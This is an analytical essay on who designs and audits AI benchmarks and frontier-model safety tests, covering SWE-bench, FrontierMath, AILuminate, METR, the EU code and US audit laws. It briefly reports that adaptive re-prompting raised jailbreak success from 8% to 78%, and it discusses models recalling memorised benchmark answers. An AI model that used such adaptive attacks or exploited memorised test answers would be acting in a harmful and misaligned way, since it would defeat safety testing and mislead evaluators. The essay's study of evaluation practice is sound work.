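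OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. It audited only the 138 problems that o3 kept failing, and an impossible problem is very likely to be among those. The true share may be higher than 16%, because nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. But o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't have been impossible to pass.

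#### Why three experts missed the faults

OpenAI says such faults are hard to catch and that finding them took several large reviews. It doesn't explain exactly why the 2024 screening failed, but the way the screening worked suggests some reasons.

To recognise that a test is too narrow, a developer has to imagine a different correct repair that the test would reject. That is difficult when the original fix is available and passes. Someone who sees "get_annotation" in both the fix and the test may not check whether the description mentioned that name. The fault is much easier to see once a model has written a working repair that fails the test because it uses another name.

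The developers in 2024 also had little help in deciding which problems to check for flaws. GPT-4o failed two-thirds of even the cleaned-up problems, in most cases probably because it wasn't good enough. Two years later, the models were so much better that each remaining failure was a reason to suspect a flaw in the problem.

The 93 developers may also have lacked the right experience. All of them knew Python and had passed a trial exercise, but OpenAI notes that they weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects. Someone who had maintained one of those projects for years might have remembered that a fix covered three faults. A developer reading the code for the first time is a practitioner of slightly different work, like a hospital nurse on her first day at the telephone advice line.

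#### What the developers couldn't fix

The audit found a second problem, which screening in 2024 could not have prevented. The projects are public, so AI companies had trained their models on them. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. An unfair test can therefore favor models that have memorized the answer.

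OpenAI also had a stake in the results because its models are scored on this benchmark. It has more reason to look for tests that reject good repairs than for tests that accept bad ones. In 2024 it asked the developers to rate every problem for tests that reject good repairs, but they could mention tests that accept bad ones only in a box for other comments. However, OpenAI's finding about memory counts against its own models' scores, which makes the audit more credible.

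OpenAI advised other companies to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but has since audited it in much the same way. Models' pass rate on its public part has also risen quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Researchers' own benchmarks

Researchers who want to help set standards for AI claim to know how to build tests that measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examines how often researchers' benchmarks for language models do this.

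The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those clearly off the subject. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded what its makers said it measured, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what the makers concluded.

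Nearly every article had a weakness. About a fifth never defined what they were measuring. Among those that did, almost half used a contested definition, as benchmarks for "harmlessness" often do. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight took its questions only from data that was easy to get, which can make results misleading. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses easy numbers, so a model's marks on it won't predict how the model handles awkward ones.

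Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or chance in the choice of questions. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, although Cronbach and Meehl wrote about this problem seventy years ago. Checking this is supposed to be the reason for involving researchers.

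The review has weaknesses too. One expert read most of the articles alone. Two experts read a sample of 46, and their average kappa was 0.52, calculated as if every possible answer were equally likely by chance. HealthBench's physicians would score about 0.55 by the same method. Researchers judging benchmarks and physicians judging chatbots therefore seem to disagree about equally often, but the comparison is rough because the questions were so different.

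The review also left out many benchmarks from specialist fields and those that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice rather than AI testing in general. It found that researchers often neglect validity, but its main results don't separate benchmarks that practitioners helped to write from the rest, so they can't show whether a nurse or a programmer would have done better.

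#### Errors in FrontierMath

Mathematics should be the easiest subject for academics to write test questions in, because each problem has a right answer that other experts can check. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Many would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. It said in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it believed most of the flags were right, and promised a full review by people. The following month, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original 350.

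This figure is a share of the whole set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath had a much higher rate of known faults than SWE-bench Verified, where at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. But developers had already removed most of the problems in SWE-bench before that audit, so the comparison doesn't show that mathematicians are more careless than programmers. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems are researchers by career and also practitioners of the work it tests, and neither kind of expertise prevented the errors.

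How much the errors mattered depends on how the scores are used. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The uncorrected scores therefore showed roughly which model was best at mathematics but underestimated how well the models could do. That underestimate matters for safety standards, which usually depend on whether a model has reached a set threshold.

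Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Independent mathematicians worked on a test that a developer had financed, so even here it is difficult to say which group made the benchmark.

### Who drew up AILuminate's hazard categories

HealthBench and FrontierMath measure abilities. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether a chatbot helps people do something dangerous or illegal. It also classifies the dangers into 12 categories.

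| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical hazards | Non-violent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Hazards that depend on context | Specialised advice (health, legal, financial and electoral); sexual content |

A working group chose the hazards in *AILuminate* by consensus (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. Volunteers led the group's eight strands of work. Most of the founding participants listed in Maginative's *MLCommons Forms Working Group to Develop AI Safety Benchmarks* are AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, and a few are universities.

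MLCommons advertises "broad involvement from leading AI companies, academia, and civil society", as AI Alliance quotes it. This is partly true, since the paper's long list of contributors includes people from Tattle, an Indian civic organisation, and from the European Commission's AI Office. But the list doesn't show who decided on the 12 categories, and by the paper's own account most of the members were technical people. MLCommons also held no public comment period, which even ISO's national bodies often provide. Ghosh and colleagues admit that public comment is a common part of making global policy.

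The working group had plenty of earlier work to draw on. According to AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, the group's documents compare its list with 17 others and find that they include largely the same hazards under different headings. That might mean that the list is right, or that similar people wrote all of them. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) found that nearly all such lists draw on the experience of people who work on AI safety, but that their authors choose the categories before looking for examples. The alternative is to let the people who attack the models sort what they find into their own categories. Nursing's classification began in a similar way in St. Louis, where the participants named the problems they remembered and arranged them later.

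#### What the categories leave out

AILuminate's makers intended it to be narrow. Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that it deals with "AI product safety", meaning dangers to or from a system's users. It therefore doesn't cover AI that acts by itself, or wider effects on the economy. Ghosh and colleagues add that it leaves out bias and environmental damage. It also tests only single questions, not long conversations, and doesn't include expert attackers.

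AILuminate uses fixed prompts, so a chatbot that does well on them might still do badly against someone who keeps trying. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval let software adjust its prompts after each failure, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

Medical accuracy is missing too, even though health advice is one of the categories. The instructions tell raters to check whether an answer to a medical question carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a professional, but not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could therefore pass after telling the woman with toothache to take twice the safe dose and ask a pharmacist, but fail if it gave her the right dose without a disclaimer. The nurse would be unlikely to agree to this rule. But it is easy to apply consistently, and raters don't need medical training to follow it, so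 a group of engineers had practical reasons to choose it.

Other definitions involve non-technical judgments. The rules bar a chatbot from demeaning people for "sensitive" characteristics but allow it to demean them for their profession or political party. Ghosh and colleagues say that a global team wrote the rules in line with American cultural norms. In a country where people are attacked for their party membership, the public might well want a different rule.

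The grades most clearly reflect who helped design the test. Except for the top grade, AILuminate grades a chatbot by comparing it with a reference built from two of the safest small models that anyone can download. If the reference gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, a chatbot that does so 2.9% of the time still counts as "Good", because its rate is less than one and a half times the reference's. Developers can use this to see whether they are keeping up with the industry. A parent would probably want to know whether 2.9% is safe enough for a child, which can't be determined from the grade.

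### Psychiatrists and Hindi speakers

MLCommons also paid for small projects with people who weren't mainly engineers, including Brainstorm, a psychiatry group at Stanford University. Its psychiatrists marked chatbots' answers about suicide and self-harm, looking for dangerous ones that ordinary raters might miss. They also devised a way to assess answers that starts from how suicidal the user seems to be. An answer that is harmless to a student writing an essay might be dangerous to someone planning suicide, and AILuminate's single definition doesn't distinguish between these users. MLCommons says a future version may use the psychiatrists' work. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often the psychiatrists and the ordinary raters disagreed.

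The project with Tattle is the closest to a test written by affected people. MLCommons had let its main suppliers produce Hindi prompts partly by machine translation. Tattle instead recruited 23 people who use Hindi in their daily lives, some of whom had worked with Tattle before. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) says they came from social work, journalism, fact-checking, psychology and gender studies, and that many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. In six 90-minute online workshops, they wrote 2,000 prompts about hate and sex-related crimes.

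Tattle chose the first of these subjects, and the contributors chose the second together. This gave them more say than most raters get. The people MLCommons hired to label answers for its main test had to follow the written rules regardless of their own beliefs. But both subjects were already on MLCommons' list, so the contributors decided what to test first and how to word it, but did not change the categories. The AIDS activists went further and helped change the definition of the disease.

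Tattle also chose participants who understood how gender, caste, religion and class combine in abuse, rather than a random sample of Hindi speakers. Such people are well placed to find insults that a translation program would miss, but their judgments may not reflect what most Hindi speakers consider hateful. A critic could ask whom the 23 participants represented, as critics asked of the activists. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* isn't a neutral account, because its lead author helped Tattle define the two hazards.

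People wrote the Tattle prompts from their own knowledge of the language, so the prompts differ from what a machine would have translated. It is unclear whether they reveal more dangerous answers. Ghosh and colleagues mention a separate report that compares them with the main suppliers' Hindi prompts, but they don't give its results. Even if the Tattle prompts drew out twice as many hateful replies, the contributors might have found real weaknesses, or they might have written more provocative questions than people normally ask.

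We found no study that compared criteria written separately by members of the public and by experts for the same AI test. The case for including users therefore still depends mainly on their right to a say and on examples from other fields, such as the AIDS trials.

### Showing that a test got better

An experimenter could run a cheap experiment with the audited problems from SWE-bench Verified. The auditors found 82 faulty problems and 56 without serious faults. The experimenter would mix them up and ask separate groups which ones to discard. The groups could include programmers who maintain the 12 projects the problems come from, programmers who don't, and researchers who build benchmarks. The experimenter would count how many of the 82 each group caught and also how many of the 56 it discarded by mistake, because a group could catch every faulty problem by discarding everything.

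Suppose the maintainers caught 70 faulty problems and the researchers 50, and each group wrongly discarded five sound ones. That would be evidence that this kind of practitioner improves this kind of test. But software engineers decided which problems counted as faulty, so programmers might do well just because they share those engineers' opinions. The experimenter could avoid relying on opinion by writing several repairs that plainly work and running the tests on them, since a test that rejects a working repair is faulty.

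Medical conversations have no such automatic check, so the experiment would be more like the comparison suggested earlier for the nurse and the researcher. Physicians, measurement researchers and people who use advice lines would each write their own criteria for the same few hundred conversations. Volunteers could then each read one chatbot answer, imagine that they had the problem it describes, and say what they would do next, so the experimenter wouldn't have to wait to see who later needed emergency treatment. The best criteria would give high scores to the answers after which volunteers chose the right next step.

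Experimenters should compare individual answers as well as whole chatbots. They might have only a dozen chatbots, which is too few to show that one set of criteria predicts behaviour better than another, but they could easily collect thousands of answers. The cases should come from hospital records, so that the right course of action depends on what turned out to be wrong with the patient rather than on one group's opinion.

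The users' criteria might do surprisingly well in such an experiment. Physicians could give full marks to an answer that mentions every danger, while the mother at midnight would mark it down because the advice to call an ambulance is in the fifth line. If volunteers missed that line, her criteria would predict their behaviour better than the physicians' would. But the volunteers wouldn't be in pain or looking after three children, so they would probably read more carefully than she does, and the experiment might underestimate how much her criteria add.

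## Who decides how frontier AI models are tested

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. The companies that train them mostly decide for themselves which dangers to test for and how bad a result has to be before they delay a release. Outside evaluators and government institutes also test these models, usually with the developer's permission. In 2026 two American states passed laws on auditing AI companies, but those laws leave many of the criteria to the companies and their auditors.

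### The developer's own thresholds

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each framework lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and commits the company to safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI's own staff chose the tests and judged how much help was meaningful.

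The details of a test can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous if it breaks into a practice computer network in at least half of the tests, and a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts (these figures are invented). If each test is a single attempt, the model is far below the threshold. But a real attacker can try again, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 52% in seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷) and 88% in twenty. Whoever decides how many attempts make up a test therefore decides whether this model counts as dangerous.

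There are good reasons to let the developer do much of this work, since its engineers can test a model for months before anyone else sees it and know which tools make it more capable. But the developer can also rewrite its framework without anyone else's approval. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

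### Outsiders who need access

METR, a Californian non-profit, tests how well AI models complete long tasks on their own. It chooses its tasks and draws its own conclusions, but before a release the developer decides when METR gets the model and what else it can see. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. Three weeks may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but showing in that time that a model lacks one is much harder, because the model may fail a test only because the evaluators haven't yet found the right tools or instructions.

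For GPT-5, later that year, OpenAI gave METR more information, including some of the model's reasoning. Because the information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before it was published. METR disclosed this in the report and said none of its other published reports had needed such approval. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Even without payment, it has to stay on good enough terms with developers to get access to their future models.

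The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, are government institutes that have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements don't allow either institute to block a release. The institutes have their own public budgets for specialists and secure facilities, and they can use secret government information about weapons that isn't available to charities.

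The US government asked for more access in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026). *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the government is asking developers for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is enough for automated tests, but probably not for a study of whether untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help.

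The public couldn't see how the reviews were supposed to work. In September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework behind them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to know the standards, requirements and structure. Smaller developers can't prepare for tests they haven't seen, and the signatories warned that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

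### When academics chaired the drafting

The European Union let outside experts write rules for developers. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how. Companies may sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The code didn't have to pass through national standards bodies, unlike the harmonised standards that JTC 21 writes.

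The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them from universities or research institutes, to run four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risk, which covered model testing. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, including developers, rights holders, civil society groups and academics.

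The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. That is faster than any procedure at ISO, but a company with a policy department can meet such a deadline more easily than a charity with one AI specialist.

The code's second draft would have required every signatory to assess the systemic risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that companies might consider, and civil society groups objected that fundamental rights had become optional. The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company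 decides for itself which ones its model poses.

The code requires evaluation by independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A company can skip this if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception may be unavoidable while there are so few evaluators, but it also gives companies little reason to help train more. Each company also sets its own risk tiers, the levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards, though it has to justify them to the AI Office.

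Academics drafted the code, but it still let developers set their own thresholds. There are at least two possible explanations. The companies may have lobbied effectively. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model providers had been invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer ways to give their views. The experts may also have concluded that nobody yet knew enough to set one threshold for every model. The drafts don't show which explanation is right, because they record the changes but not the discussions behind them.

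Industry also had complaints. The trade association CCIA Europe objected to the burden of external risk assessments and to disclosures it thought would endanger trade secrets. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

Much of the code the 13 experts wrote is about procedures, documents and deadlines rather than abstract theory. The code is still a poor example of practitioners setting standards, because people who run tests for a living could comment like everyone else, but the AI Office reserved no role for them.

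### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to bring in more people before the formal process begins by writing "zero drafts". A zero draft is a preliminary text of a standard that NIST writes from public comments and then proposes to a standards body. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by the project's leader, explains that people kept asking NIST for standards as soon as possible and for expertise from a much wider range of people, though each makes the other harder to achieve.

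For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it after further rounds of comment. Anyone can comment by email, so a nurse or an evaluator can object while the scope of the standard is still open, without needing an appointment from a national body or a travel budget. The comments become part of the public record, so a reader could in principle check whose suggestions reached the text, which is impossible with JTC 21's confidential drafts.

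But an invitation to comment is a weak form of participation, as the Dutch trial with family doctors showed. NIST decides what to keep, and the standards body that receives the draft can change it again. A company that ignored the invitation could still send engineers to that body's committee to rewrite the parts it disliked.

NIST announced the pilot project in March 2025 and chose two topics. Work is further along on the first, which covers what developers should tell the public about their models and datasets. NIST released an outline in September 2025 and a full draft in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September. The draft is supposed to go to a standards body after further revision, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

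The second topic, testing, matters more here. NIST took comments on its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) until September 2025, but at the end of July 2026 the text was still an outline. The standard is meant to be general. It will help organisations define their requirements and plan their tests, but it won't focus on particular testing methods, so it wouldn't specify how many attempts a model should get at breaking into a network.

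The caution has a scientific basis. In its 2024 plan, NIST listed testing methods among the topics that urgently needed standards, but said some parts needed more study first. It put test datasets in a lower tier because they were not yet mature enough for standards. It also warned that a standard written before the science is ready can be counterproductive or "even technically incoherent". But state laws have already set dates for audits.

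### Who writes the auditors' criteria

Four American measures from 2026 give outside auditors a role, and all of them let the company choose and pay its auditor. They differ in which standards the auditor must apply.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What the auditor applies |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework |
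| California SB 813 | Companies that choose to hire a state-designated auditor | Methods that the auditor lists when it applies to the state |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | "Widely recognized industry standards", where suitable ones exist |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | No common method; the companies will meet to set standards |

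#### Illinois

Illinois is the only one of these states to require audits of large frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

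The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines what counts as a catastrophe, but each developer describes how it will recognise a model that could cause one. An auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model. Two developers could therefore both get a clean report even if one set its cyber threshold at one success in ten attempts and the other at nine in ten.

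The audit could still be valuable because the auditor might catch a company that promises twenty attempts per test and runs only five. Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, which is more than METR could demand. However, the developer may make them read the materials on its premises and restrict their notes.

Illinois's AI safety law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have written such standards for decades, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the audits "all liability and no standards", while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The bill may have been easier for those two companies to support because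 they already had frameworks and the law lets them keep writing their own.

NIST's testing draft is unlikely to become a standard before the first Illinois audits, which are due in 2028. Even if a standards body received the draft early in 2027, it could take three years to publish a standard. The first auditors will probably have to work out their own methods. They would then be setting standards as practitioners, but without a committee and with the developer as their client.

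#### California

SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified and to seek out the most lenient certifier.

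A later version was the only one that would have let a public body decide what auditors measure. It would have created a state commission to write standards at two levels, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as a minimum for complying with California law and an advanced level for systems that went well beyond it.

The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 is more modest. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", covering the auditor's expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. In its application, the auditor proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Of the four measures, the law gives practitioners the most formal say.

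It also means two designated auditors can use different tests, and a company can hire the one whose test it expects to pass. The agency could reduce this problem by being strict about which methods it accepts. To do that it would need to know which methods are good, and for advice it has to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts". The law doesn't reserve places in these groups for consumers or workers. Their organisations, like the auditors, are on a list of groups for the agency to consult "as appropriate".

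Even engineers from competing companies may all prefer a cheap test, as on the chatbot committee. A company can also ignore the arrangement, because the law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, and passing an audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405, signed on the same day, deals with the auditors' conduct. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before carrying out any audit covered by the law. They must also name the standards they use, explain any claims about the accuracy of their methods and report important gaps in the access they got, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out. The last duty is especially useful because it lets the public learn, for example, that an auditor saw no internal test results, which a simple pass would hide.

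The law relies on industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". When they aren't, auditors have to use their own judgment. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of the bill for this reason. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, its representative called a registry premature because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. BABL AI, an auditing firm that the bill would regulate, supported it. The firm may have been acting out of public spirit, but registration also makes auditing services easier to sell.

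Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the ones in AB 1405, so the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private body, has in effect written part of the law for them. Accountants have long experience of checking whether a company follows its procedures, but much less of finding out whether a model can design a toxin.

#### The accord and the pledges

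On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee this work. The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, names no common auditor or testing method.

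The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the companies are to meet to "establish standards and best practices". They could hold every seat at these meetings, although ANSI's criteria say producers should hold at most a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. The accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. The standards that six companies wrote for themselves could then become the law's starting text.

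A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" may widen the discussion. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force will work with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, and deliver a report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, so by about the start of February 2027. The firm doesn't describe any role for the force in choosing tests.

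Two developers had already promised to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies do this in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can see tests while they are running and ask why one was dropped, which is a great improvement on having three weeks with a finished model. But they also work alongside the people whose work they may have to criticise. The value of these promises depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can publish without permission, and what happens if the company asks them to leave.

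### Testers who depend on the companies they test

Very few people have years of experience testing frontier models, and most of them got it at a developer or at an organisation that developers gave access to their models, because nobody else had the models. The Commission's argument against excluding experts with a stake in the outcome from JTC 21 therefore applies even more strongly to a committee on frontier testing.

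Employees who test a developer's models depend on it for their salaries, auditors depend on it for fees, and METR depends on it for access. Many evaluators also know that a developer could be their next employer, and probably their best-paying one.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it gives readers a reason to doubt a test without improving the test itself. Illinois requires an audit report to name the people involved and their conflicts of interest, though the developer can black out parts of the report to protect trade secrets or security. SB 813 requires designated auditors to report changes in their funding that affect their independence. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve the GPT-5 report, so readers could take that into account, but they couldn't tell whether the approval had changed anything.

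Paying auditors from a separate source would change their incentives. Illinois and SB 813 already forbid companies to make an auditor's payment depend on the result, but a company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois will have only a few developers to audit, so an auditor that loses one could lose a large part of its income.

Good experimental evidence on this comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80%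 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the money alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but it can repeat an AI test only if the first team recorded its methods and the developer still has the same version of the model. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of competent auditors. With only three, each developer would soon know them all. Somebody would also have to collect the money, presumably through a levy on developers, who would then want a say in how the fund spent it.

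Rotation can apply to firms or to people. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, so that familiarity doesn't turn into loyalty. In AI testing, a new evaluator would spend much of her first months learning how the developer's systems work, and would have to leave by the time she knew them well. She would notice more of what she had missed than the developer would.

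California considered a related remedy, a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start work at the developer within days of finishing. The longer ban might have led young evaluators to refuse audit work, because it would have kept them from the best jobs in their field for a year. But the shorter ban does little about the hope of a job, which can influence an auditor long before she applies.

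The last remedy is for a public body to appoint the evaluators or the people who write the tests, so that the developer can't replace anyone for being strict. But the appointing body's preferences will then matter instead of the developer's, as they probably did at the American accounting board. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Someone who cared mainly about discrimination would have lost a public evaluator without any developer's involvement. Public appointment can also be as secretive as a private contract, which was the complaint about the federal review in Washington. And the government must be able to recognise good evaluators and pay them enough to stay.

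For Illinois-style audits, the most promising option seems to be funding auditors separately and assigning them at random, provided that someone repeats a sample of their work. This directly reduces auditors' dependence on fees, and it has been shown to work in at least one setting. For a committee that writes tests, disclosure and public appointment make more sense, because the committee needs people with experience inside the companies, and its other members can outvote them.

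None of the four remedies gives an evaluator access to a model. That requires a legal right, such as the one in the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it and appoint independent experts to do the work. But engineers who have to hand over a model don't have to mention odd results they have seen, so evaluators will still depend on people choosing to tell them some of what they need to know.
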